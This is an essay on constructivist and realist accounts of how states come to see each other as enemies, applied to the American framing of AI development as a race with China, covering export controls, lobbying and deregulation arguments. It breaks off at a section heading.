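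Wendt's concession is larger than he makes it sound. In 1992, he argued that anarchy had no logic of its own apart from what states did. By 1999, he thought that a new system leans towards self-help from the beginning, and that states need time and favourable conditions to overcome this. Copeland pointed out that Wendt now expected states to behave egoistically in the early stages of contact. In this later account, interaction can still change what states want, but it no longer starts from a neutral position.

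### Is the slogan trivial or false?

Davide Fiammenghi is the sharpest of these critics. In *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong* (2018), he grants that states' identities can change and that international politics is a social activity, but he says no realist ever denied either point. He also finds it unsurprising that two states become enemies by dealing with each other, since they could hardly do so any other way. He thinks Wendt's claim is interesting only if it means that all the states in a system share the same norms for long periods and that these norms explain whether they fight, and he argues that this version is false.

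Fiammenghi also defends Waltz against the charge that he assumed all states are alike. On his reading, Waltz allowed for both peaceful states and conquerors, and held only that competition will continue unless all or nearly all states become permanently peaceful. For example, a state may ally with another it dislikes because both fear a third. Centuries later, three states with completely different cultures may do the same. None of them needs to be selfish by nature, because the situation pushes each to behave as if it were.

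His historical evidence is awkward for Wendt, who dates the Lockean culture of limited rivalry from 1648. The period since includes the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years War, the partitions of Poland and both world wars. Wendt calls the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War "temporary regressions" that began when one state had an internal revolution and rejected the shared norms. Fiammenghi replies that they were temporary only because France and Germany lost, and that both came close to conquering the whole European system. If a state can abandon a culture after centuries of learning it, the state cannot have internalized it very deeply.

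These regressions also strengthen Copeland's case because, in Wendt's own account, each began inside a single state and quickly forced that state's neighbours to change their behaviour. According to Fiammenghi, Wendt moved closer to Copeland's view in 2003, when he argued that a world state was inevitable and that the system would remain unstable as long as great powers could use violence without being held accountable.

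Another of Fiammenghi's examples is less convincing. He points out that Belgium in 1940 did not want to destroy Germany, though a member of a Hobbesian culture supposedly should. But Wendt says explicitly that a state content with what it has may be forced to act like a conqueror when it faces an enemy. So Belgium could hold the role of enemy without sharing Germany's aims.

Fiammenghi's choice between trivial and false also leaves out the more limited interest reading. That reading isn't trivial, because Waltz's theory works without any change in what states want. The wars of the eighteenth century don't refute it, because the interest reading doesn't require norms shared across a whole continent. Fiammenghi reasonably doubts that states form their domestic identities mainly by dealing with each other, but the interest reading needs those dealings to have only some effect. His criticism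 counts heavily against claims about cultures that last for centuries, but much less against a claim about two particular rivals.

### When guarding pays

A state that follows Wendt's advice to act on probabilities may still have reason to guard against a rival that is probably not hostile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state loses 100 if it trusts a rival that turns out to be hostile. If it guards against the rival, it always loses 10 but is completely protected. If the chance of hostility is *p*, the average loss from trusting is 100 × *p*, so guarding is better whenever *p* is above 0.1.

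If the chance that the rival is dangerous is 0.15, the state should guard against it, even though the rival is probably harmless. A government can therefore follow Wendt's advice exactly and still arm against a state that it expects to remain peaceful. A government that always assumes the worst would act differently only when the chance is below 0.1. At 0.01, for example, it would spend 10 to avoid an average loss of 1.

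So far, we have assumed that guarding has no effect on the rival. Even if guarding made the rival hostile, the guarded state would lose nothing more, because we have also assumed that it is perfectly safe. In reality, a hostile rival harms even a well-defended state, which may lose trade, have to keep up an arms race and run some risk of war. Suppose this harm comes to 40. The expected loss from guarding is then 10 plus 40 times the chance of hostility, and guarding is the better choice once that chance passes about 0.17.

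Suppose guarding also raises the chance of hostility by 0.2. If the chance starts at 0.2, the average loss from trusting is 20. The average loss from guarding appears to be 18, so a government that overlooks its own effect on the rival will guard. But guarding raises the chance to 0.4, which brings the average loss to 26, so the government would have done better to trust. Guarding is now better only if the initial chance is above 0.3.

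This result holds on both the conduct and interest readings, though the damage would probably last longer on the interest reading. But it depends on the stakes. The table gives the initial chance of hostility above which guarding has the lower expected loss, for the original loss of 100 and for a loss of 10,000, which might represent the end of the state's independence.

| Assumptions about guarding | Loss of 100 | Loss of 10,000 |
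|---|---|---|
| Protects completely and does not affect the rival | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| A hostile rival still costs 40, and guarding does not affect the rival | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| A hostile rival still costs 40, and guarding adds 0.2 to the chance of hostility | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| A hostile rival still costs 40 per cent of the loss, and guarding adds 0.2 to the chance of hostility | 0.30 | 0.135 |

The third row shows why very high stakes favour the realist. Guarding makes the rival considerably more likely to be hostile, but it is still worthwhile if the initial chance of hostility was above about 1 in 500. No intelligence service can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely, so a government that cannot rule out hostility will behave much like one that assumes it.

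The fourth row shows a limit to this argument. If guarding reduces the loss only by a fixed proportion, provoking a rival becomes more dangerous as the stakes rise. For example, a state that arms against a nuclear power may still suffer terribly if the two go to war. In the fourth row, guarding is worthwhile only if the initial chance is above about 0.13, however large the possible loss. High stakes therefore favour the realist only where guarding contains the damage.

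Small yearly risks add up, which supports Copeland's concern with the future. If a peaceful rival has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, the chance that it will do so within twenty years is about 18 per cent. This could justify precautions against a state that nobody fears today. But if the precautions themselves raise the yearly chance to 3 per cent, the twenty-year chance rises to about 46 per cent. A state also needs to take precautions now only if waiting until the rival changed would leave too little time. Copeland's argument is therefore most persuasive where a lost lead is hard to regain, and less so where a state would have years of warning.

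Realists can therefore still claim that no relationship is guaranteed to last, and that some precautions are sensible even against a probable friend. But uncertainty alone does not show that every strong state deserves the same suspicion, or that taking precautions must mean treating a rival as an enemy. Constructivists have to give up the idea that anarchy exerts no pressure of its own, and probably also the idea that cultures bind whole systems of states for centuries. They can still claim that the danger depends on the relationship, and that precautions can increase the danger. How much they increase it depends on how much of a rival's hostility comes from the way other states treat it and how much from its own politics, which cannot be determined from anarchy or the arithmetic.

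## How domestic politics makes another state an enemy

Realists such as Copeland criticize Wendt for setting domestic politics aside, and so do some scholars who share his view that people construct state identities. These scholars think people do much of this within their own country, where they also form their ideas of who the enemy is.

Smith (2000), in *Wendt's world*, observes that Wendt's definition of the state leaves little room for domestic debate about what kind of state it is. Wendt knows that such debate matters, and Zehfuss (2001), in *Constructivism and identity*, quotes his remark that what makes Germany "Germany" is mainly what Germans, rather than outsiders, say and do. But Wendt treats this part of identity as given before states interact, so his theory doesn't explain it.

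### Images that come before the meeting

In the mid-1990s, Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney criticised Wendt's story of Ego and Alter. They asked why either should take an interest in the other, and argued that Wendt had already given both the motive of protecting themselves. They wrote that each culture brings to an encounter images of itself and others "prefigured by myths, texts, and traditions" (quoted in *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, E-International Relations). They wanted scholars to study these images before studying what happens when two peoples meet.

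By 1999 Wendt had accepted much of this, as his remarks on the European conquest of the Americas show. He also explains that old images survive because schooling and ritual preserve a group's stories about who it is and how it relates to others. Leaders can use these stories to mobilise even people who don't personally believe them.

The criticism makes it harder to test Wendt's claim that later exchanges can change what states think of each other, but doesn't refute it. If Alter answers Ego's first gesture with hostility, an observer who starts with that gesture will conclude that the exchange caused the hostility, even though Alter may already have been hostile.

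### Why a state might need dangers

David Campbell goes further, arguing in *Writing Security* (1998, first published in 1992) that states depend on naming dangers. He begins with insurance, where an event becomes a risk only when somebody classifies it and calculates its probability. Campbell accepts that disease, accidents and political violence kill people. But people cannot attend to every danger, and he argues that the ones they select do not closely match the harm done.

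The United States declared a "war" on illegal drugs although legal drugs caused many more deaths. Campbell thinks Americans have more readily seen something as dangerous when it could be portrayed as alien, dirty, sick or subversive. Sometimes people seem dangerous just because they live differently. The United States once excluded writers on ideological grounds, including the novelist Gabriel García Márquez.

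Campbell then applies this to the state, which in his view has no identity apart from the repeated acts that separate inside from outside. He considers foreign policy one of the most important of these acts. A state that achieved perfect security would have nothing left to do, so states need dangers to continue existing. In his summary, *US foreign policy*, Campbell goes beyond the idea that foreign policy has domestic sources and says that it helps create the nation it is supposed to represent.

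Comparing harm with alarm is useful because researchers can check it, though a death count is not the only reasonable measure of how much alarm a danger deserves. A new disease that is spreading fast may deserve more alarm than an old one that kills more people. The larger argument is much harder to check. Campbell says he is interested in the political consequences of describing the world one way instead of another, and doubts that scholars can specify the "real causes" of events. If every state always needs dangers, that need cannot explain why Americans fear one country more than another, or fear the same country more in some years than in others.

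### Reading what Moscow read

Ted Hopf developed a method that can address such differences. In *Social construction of international politics* (2002), he tried to recover how Russians understood themselves in 1955 and in 1999, then used the results to interpret Moscow's foreign policy in each period. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, he thought what people read on the Moscow subway was as important as the Foreign Ministry's archives. He reasoned that officials belong to their own society and use its categories to understand foreigners. In 1955 these categories included class, modernity, the Russian nation and the "new Soviet man", and Hopf argued that they made some alliances easier to imagine than others.

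The method has an important advantage over inferring a state's identity from its behaviour, because a novel or newspaper article unrelated to foreign policy gives separate evidence of how people see themselves. But a scholar who already knows what Moscow did may pick out the identities that fit it. A stricter version would have readers classify the texts without knowing which policy the scholar wanted to explain.

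Hopf later applied the approach to the early Cold War. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, James Richter praised his chapter on Nikita Khrushchev, in which Hopf argues that greater tolerance of difference at home carried over into foreign policy. Other reviewers had doubts about the method. According to the publisher's description of Hopf's book, this tolerance led to a new and bloody front in the decolonizing world, so it did not make the Soviet Union more peaceful. Presumably, a government that could accept different kinds of socialist at home could also see more foreign movements as worth supporting.

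### Germany's two lessons

Zehfuss doubts that identity can explain what constructivists use it to explain. Her example is German policy after the Cold War. In August 1990 the United States asked Germany to send minesweepers to the eastern Mediterranean, treating it as a country that used its forces abroad. Germany refused, citing its constitution. But by 1995 its forces had taken part in United Nations missions from Cambodia to Bosnia. In Wendt's terms, Germany's allies had offered it a new role, which it gradually accepted.

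After 1945, many Germans drew two lessons from the Nazi period, "never again war" and "never again dictatorship", and saw no conflict between them until the war in Bosnia. Peter Glotz, a Social Democrat, argued that Germans had fought enough wars and were unsuited to policing the world. In 1995 Joschka Fischer, a leader of the Greens, asked his party whether pacifists could simply accept the victory of violence in Bosnia. The foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, reminded parliament that Allied armies had freed Germany from the Nazis, and concluded that Germany had a duty to help because of its history.

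Zehfuss concludes that there was no single German identity that could change and then cause a new policy. Wendt's theory requires identity to be open to change yet settled enough to act as a cause. Zehfuss argues that a more sophisticated definition of identity would not make the theory work.

This goes too far. People disagree about what counts as poverty, but researchers can still measure it under a stated definition and study its effects. In the same way, they could record which reading of "never again" each party adopted, and whether it did so before or after the allies asked for help. Zehfuss is right, though, that a phrase such as "Germany now sees itself as" often describes only the winning side of an argument. The same caution applies to the United States, where views on competition with China diverge, as Lin and Ralston (2026) argue in *The Elusive Consensus*.

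### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of security studies proposed that one side can win such an argument through a process they called securitization. It has three steps, which an invented case can illustrate.

Suppose a foreign company wants to buy a port. A regulator would normally examine the effects on prices and safety, but a minister announces that the sale would endanger the nation's survival. This first step is called a securitizing move: a speaker presents something as an existential threat to something people value. In the second step, the audience, here perhaps parliament, decides whether to accept the claim. If it does, the government can take the third step and use exceptional measures, such as blocking the sale by decree and keeping its evidence secret.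 Otherwise, the regulator carries on as before.

The theory treats the minister's statement as a speech act, like a bet or a promise. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book: "by saying the words, something is done".

Stritzel (2007) finds several internal tensions in the theory. For example, if the words themselves turn an issue into a matter of security, it is unclear why the audience must agree. If its agreement is necessary, researchers need to know what it already believed and why it trusted the speaker. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* also criticises the original theory for giving the audience little to do except say yes or no.

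When officials simply react to a danger, a change in the danger should explain a change in policy. In securitization, policy can change while the facts about the port stay the same, because people have come to accept a claim about those facts. A government may both react to a real danger and securitize it, so an analyst has to ask how much of the alarm the danger explains.

| Evidence | What a reaction to danger would predict | What would suggest that domestic claims added to the alarm |
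|---|---|---|
| Timing | Alarm rises after the rival's forces or conduct change | Alarm rises around an election or budget dispute, without such a change |
| Comparison | Similar conduct by other states causes similar alarm | Similar conduct by other states causes little alarm |
| Concessions | Costly concessions reduce alarm | Officials dismiss even costly concessions |
| Private records | Secret assessments match public warnings | Secret assessments are much calmer |

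No row is decisive, because officials may have good reasons to treat two states differently, or to doubt a concession that a hostile state could also make without losing much. But if several rows point the same way, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

### The "China threat" in American writing

Pan (2004), in *The 'China Threat' in American Self-Imagination*, argues that American writing about China reveals much about how Americans see themselves. Many believe that their country is exceptional and that all other countries are moving towards its system. A successful, undemocratic China challenges this belief. The Diplomat's *How American Exceptionalism Gave Rise to the China Threat Theory* (2024) makes a similar case. It quotes Kenneth Wherry, a Nebraska politician who promised in 1940 to lift Shanghai up until it was "just like Kansas City", and argues that Americans now see China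 as a pupil that went wrong.

According to Pan, the other half of the image comes from realism. Many American strategists had studied strategy or international relations theory but not China. They reasoned that China might be a threat because it was not an ally, and that the United States should prepare for one. Some argued that China's size alone would endanger weaker American allies, even if China were entirely peaceful.

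The evidence on timing is mixed. Pan notes that this reasoning grew stronger after the Cold War, when the United States had lost its main enemy. But China's economy quadrupled between 1978 and 2004, so realists can attribute the same rise in concern to China's growing power.

Pan's comparison is also open to question. He points out that Americans do not regard India or Australia as threats, though both are large and successful. But neither was threatening to use force against Taiwan, which the United States supported.

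Pan's evidence on concessions is stronger. China signed agreements against the spread of weapons, supported the American "war on terror" and let several provocations pass, including the discovery of listening devices in an aircraft built for its president. Pan found that American analysts dismissed such steps as deceptive or unimportant. If China's size would make it dangerous even when peaceful, no concession could show that it was safe. But some of these steps required little sacrifice from China, and a sceptical analyst could reasonably have wanted more.

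Pan relies mainly on published arguments, so his study provides little evidence of what officials believed in private. It is also better evidence of securitizing moves, or attempts to present China as a threat, than of their acceptance. He thinks realists had great influence in Washington, but an article warning about China does not prove that Congress or the public agreed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"*, US–China relations stayed fairly cooperative through the 2000s, partly because the attacks of 11 September 2001 diverted American attention. A long-standing belief in American exceptionalism cannot by itself explain that cooperation. Pan could reply that terrorism had temporarily replaced China as the main danger. If so, alarm about China should rise when other enemies fade, which researchers could check against later periods.

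### Real threats and China's own images

The obvious objection to Campbell and Pan is that some dangers exist before anyone names them. In Wendt's example of a hotel fire, the fire's meaning depends on the guests' beliefs, but guests whose beliefs stop them from trying to escape will die. He thinks such cases are rare in international politics, but missiles that land near Taiwan are dangerous whatever American writers call them. A researcher can accept this and still ask why some writers treated the missiles as evidence of a threat to the United States itself.

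China's missile tests of 1995 and 1996 also show how domestic politics in two countries can interact. The tests followed a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. In Pan's account, China meant them mainly to impress its own public and to intimidate Taiwan. Many Americans took them as proof of Chinese belligerence, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. The deployment shocked Chinese officials, and some began rereading George Kennan, the American diplomat who had proposed containing the Soviet Union. An anti-American book became a bestseller in China.

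Pan concentrates on American images of China, but China has also produced images of the United States. Wang's *From Paper Tiger to Real Leviathan* traces Chinese views of the United States since 1949. For part of that period, people in China were taught that America was the most sinister Western power and was trying to corrupt Chinese culture with decadent "bourgeois" ideas. They were also taught that it was a "paper tiger", weakened by the Vietnam War and by racial conflict at home.

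These lessons were useful at home because they presented foreign ideas as a danger to the nation, but they also had some basis in events. The United States had placed its Seventh Fleet between Taiwan and the mainland after the Communist victory in the civil war, and China regarded the United States as its main security threat. Domestic politics and American conduct therefore both contributed to China's image of the United States. Neither government could fully control how it was described by the other country's politicians and teachers.

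### When the enemy is useful at home

If a state's hostility comes largely from its own politics, kind treatment from abroad may do little to reduce it. In the earlier example, five rounds of racing by A raised the chance that B was hostile from 0.50 to about 0.70, because each round turned a security-seeking B hostile with probability 0.1. Suppose that 0.08 of this 0.1 comes from B's domestic politics and would remain whatever A did. If A held back for all five rounds, the chance would still rise to about 0.67. An observer who ignored B's domestic politics might wrongly conclude that A's restraint had failed because B was hostile from the start.

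Another state's conduct can still matter by helping one side in a domestic argument. Chinese writers who warned of containment could cite the American carriers as evidence, and a visible American concession might have helped their opponents. But the effect would depend on who reported the concession, how they reported it, and whether anyone in power wanted to use it.

A state may come to be seen as an enemy partly because people in another country gain from treating it as a threat. A politician may win votes by promising protection, a military service may get a larger budget, and companies may win contracts or lighter regulation. AI companies that lobby over competition with China might benefit in this way. In *Constructing Visions of China*, Breslin (2006) argues that the dominant Western images of China exaggerated its wealth and power, partly because of the actions of influential people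 in the West.

If people stand to gain from warning about a rival, that is a reason to examine the warning closely, but it doesn't make the warning false. A more informative test is whether their warnings change with the rival's conduct or with what they stand to gain.

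## The American framing of AI as a race with China

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. People who use it usually claim that the two countries compete over AI, that they are racing to the same goal, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. The first claim can be true without the other two. Airbus and Boeing have competed for decades with no finish line, and a country that reaches a goal first may gain little if others soon catch up.

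Most of the urgency comes from the third claim, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research at some point. The leading country's progress would then speed up before anyone else's, and a small gap would become too wide to close. The leader could use its systems to design new weapons and defences until it could easily disarm its opponents, including those with nuclear weapons. All of this assumes the leader can control its own AI.

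An example with invented numbers shows how a small lead might grow. Suppose AI systems in countries A and B double in capability every six months, and A is six months ahead, so its systems are twice as capable as B's. At a certain level, AI takes over the research and the doubling time falls to one month. A reaches this level six months before B, so its systems double six times before B gets there and are then 64 times as capable as B's. But if B can always copy A's systems within two months, A's advantage never exceeds a factor of four.

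The third claim therefore depends on how easily AI spreads. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is evidence against a lasting lead under past conditions, but supporters of the doctrine expect the gap to widen only after AI takes over the research.

### What each document wants to win

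China's plans helped start the American debate. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". The commission wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. A government could support all of these measures solely because it believed it was unprepared.

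In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). AGI here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. The commission treated AGI as something a country could acquire before its rival, which adds the second claim and suggests the third.

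The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by describing the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI. But several of the president's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on American rather than Chinese technology, which is closer to a contest for market share than to a race for a decisive weapon.

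In September 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He did not say what winning would mean. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said it was important to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

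| Source | What winning means | Role given to China |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on AI, 2021 | Staying ahead in research and military use | A competitor gaining ground |
| US–China commission, 2024 | Acquiring AGI first | The other contender for a single prize |
| Action plan, 2025, as Sacks explained it | Worldwide use of American technology | A rival supplier |
| Trump, 2026 | Not specified | The country in second place |

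A competing supplier is a rival in Wendt's terms, because it can lose customers and still exist. Under the dominance doctrine, the other country is close to an enemy, because the loser would keep its independence only if the winner allowed it. Officials use the word "race" for both kinds of competition, so a foreign government may find it hard to tell which they mean.

### Who promotes the framing

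Researchers worried about this language before most of these documents appeared. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the story of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race, as *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) recounts. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, argued that the main danger was the perception of a race, which could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems.

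In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI may at some point let a leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely (a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues). But he calls the story that the United States and China are already racing for that advantage a fiction, and he thinks it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the story of an AI race with China. The article in Transformer, by one of the four, draws on that work. It follows the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional testimony, and compares it with the contracts, investments and government connections of the people who made it.

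In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

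Contracts of this kind are evidence that a speaker had a motive, not that the speaker was insincere. Someone who truly feared China might well choose to build software for the Pentagon, and the article allows that some advocates are true believers.

OpenAI's submission to the government before the action plan is stronger evidence. It mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Fear of China could lead a company to favour some of these policies, but it is less likely to lead to exactly the list the company would want for commercial reasons.

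The article also describes a network of foundations, think tanks and officials behind the Biden administration's approach. One of the foundations, Open Philanthropy, funded two of the think tanks. The article discloses that this foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer itself. Ideas could have spread through these funding ties, but officials may have reached the same view independently.

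Other scholars have studied the language itself. In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race revives old racial fears of China and borrows from the idea of a "clash of civilizations". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, found a related pattern, which it calls "AI nationalism", in which speakers presented American companies as building technology that carries the nation's values. One speaker said that China insists on AI that reinforces the Communist Party's values.

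That remark is about a government's policy, and people can check whether it is true. McInerney's criticism applies more clearly when speakers treat Chinese people or culture as the danger. The distinction matters for the constructivist account because a government's policy is far easier to change than a civilization's character.

### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of the framing reply that the rivalry is real and that a government would be foolish not to say so. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, points to Chinese laws that compel companies to share sensitive data with the state. He also argues that "civil-military fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and military technology, contributes to an AI-powered military build-up. Bauschard (2026), who criticises the framing in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI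 while China continues.

The political scientist Graham Allison has a more structural reason to take the rivalry seriously. In *Destined for War* (2017), he examined sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. On this view, the danger comes from the shift in power and would remain even if nobody named it. But Allison's cases do not show that naming it is harmless, because in many of them the two sides had also come to describe each other as threats.

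Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful argument for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of a few months could be decisive, because armies without superintelligent AI would be hopelessly outclassed. He expected China's government to recognize the importance of AGI later and become a formidable competitor, so his argument does not require China to be racing already. If he is right, waiting for proof that China is racing would waste the American lead.

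Aschenbrenner also had a peaceful ending in mind. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He hoped an early offer would prevent last-ditch attacks on Western AI projects.

This is the earlier argument that when the stakes are very high, even a small chance of disaster justifies guarding against it. That argument fails if guarding does not contain the damage, and racing may not contain it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would encourage both countries to neglect safety, so the winner might lose control of its own systems. Aschenbrenner's settlement also depends on China staying calm while it falls permanently behind. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

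Americans have been wrong about arms races before. In the late 1950s, many experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four such missiles, when the United States had about forty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. The United States began the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme to build one.

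The Bulletin's article still judges that the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb in 1942 were right, given how little they knew about Germany. It also describes the threat from the Chinese Communist Party as real, and it recommends continuing to gather intelligence and assessing it soberly. The best case for the framing is therefore that a state may have to act before it knows whether the other side is racing, and that case weakens if officials stop checking.

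### Restricting chips and selling them

Modern AI depends on advanced chips, and the leading designs are American. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to these chips and the equipment for making them. The Commission on AI had recommended tighter equipment controls the year before, and one of its commissioners, Jason Matheny, was among the officials behind the new rules. In early 2025 senior officials told Axios reporters that every move had aimed to stop China from reaching the goal first.

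This suggests that belief in a race influenced the controls. But the expectation that AGI was close and would give the winner lasting dominance became popular in Washington mainly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after the controls appeared. Some of the officials involved had probably thought about AGI for years. For the rest, ordinary concern about Chinese military power would have been enough reason to support the controls. The race framing probably explains why the controls became so broad better than it explains why they began.

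The Trump administration used the same language to relax export controls on chips. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The number sold to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test every shipment. The administration described the change in the Federal Register (2026) as necessary to secure the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

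A wish to win can lead to either policy, depending on the kind of victory sought. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes military from economic victory. Someone preparing for a war with AI weapons would keep chips from the other side. Someone seeking economic supremacy might sell them, as Sacks recommended, so that Chinese companies would rely on American technology and have less reason to develop their own. In April 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

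The framing supports either policy, so something else must explain why the administration changed course. Trump announced the H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping, and the new licensing policy followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. Phenomenal World (2025) had already attributed the shift away from denying chips to China to the influence of American technology businesses, which were looking abroad because the controls limited their profits. In this case the framing looks more like a justification for the change than its cause.

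The sales are also hard to reconcile with the dominance doctrine. A government that expected a lead of a few months to settle the future of the world would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips for training AI. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve the sales faster. The administration could reply that it still withheld the most advanced chips and capped the numbers. Selling less advanced chips in limited numbers fits a policy of staying ahead, but not a race in which every month matters.

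Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. By then Beijing had itself restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

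The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Its timing owed more to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill to control remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump described relations with China as very good on the day the administration issued the rule. His view of China had not obviously hardened, so a new sense of threat is a poor explanation for the rule. The framing of AI as a race may still help explain why the scandal was so damaging, since diverting ordinary goods to China would have attracted much less attention.

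### The argument against regulation

American companies and politicians have also used the race to oppose regulation at home. Abiri calls the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and rejects the three assumptions behind it: that a lead will last, that rules seriously slow companies down, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the rules would.

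Technology companies opposed regulation before AGI was a political issue. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies also resist rules without mentioning China. In 2023, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if its regulations proved too strict.

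Americans also cite China for opposite reasons when arguing against AI regulation. At the Senate hearings, one speaker warned against copying China's regulations, which put the state in charge. Others have opposed American rules because Chinese companies would supposedly not face similar ones. Sacks, for example, said that Biden's executive order on AI had held American companies back without asking "whether China would do the same". Both claims about China could be true, since a government can censor what AI systems say but do little to regulate their safety. But because both are used to argue against regulation, the opposition to regulation probably came before the claims about China.

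The argument does not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House approved the ban in 2025, but it did not become law. In securitization terms, the supporters made a securitizing move that their audience did not fully accept.

People who believe in the rivalry do not always oppose limits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for tighter chip controls on China, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he writes that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Yet in the same essay he argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump gave his answer about winning the next day, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he wanted both guardrails and a continued lead over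 China.

One way to test whether fear of China causes opposition to AI limits or only justifies it would be to offer rules that bind both countries equally. Officials who oppose limits only because China might overtake the United States should find such rules much easier to accept, while companies that simply want less regulation should resist them almost as strongly as before. The evidence so far is limited and mixed. The administration has threatened to leave international AI agreements, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But the United States has since begun to discuss AI with China, so American officials may soon have to say which limits they would accept if China accepted them too.

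## Whether the race framing has changed what China wants from AI

Whether China would accept limits on AI depends on what it wants AI for, and American policy may already have changed those aims. The race framing influenced that policy, though other causes mattered too. The framing was a self-fulfilling prophecy only if Americans' belief in a race was unfounded at first and their policy changed China in a way that would not have happened otherwise.

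### What China wanted in 2017

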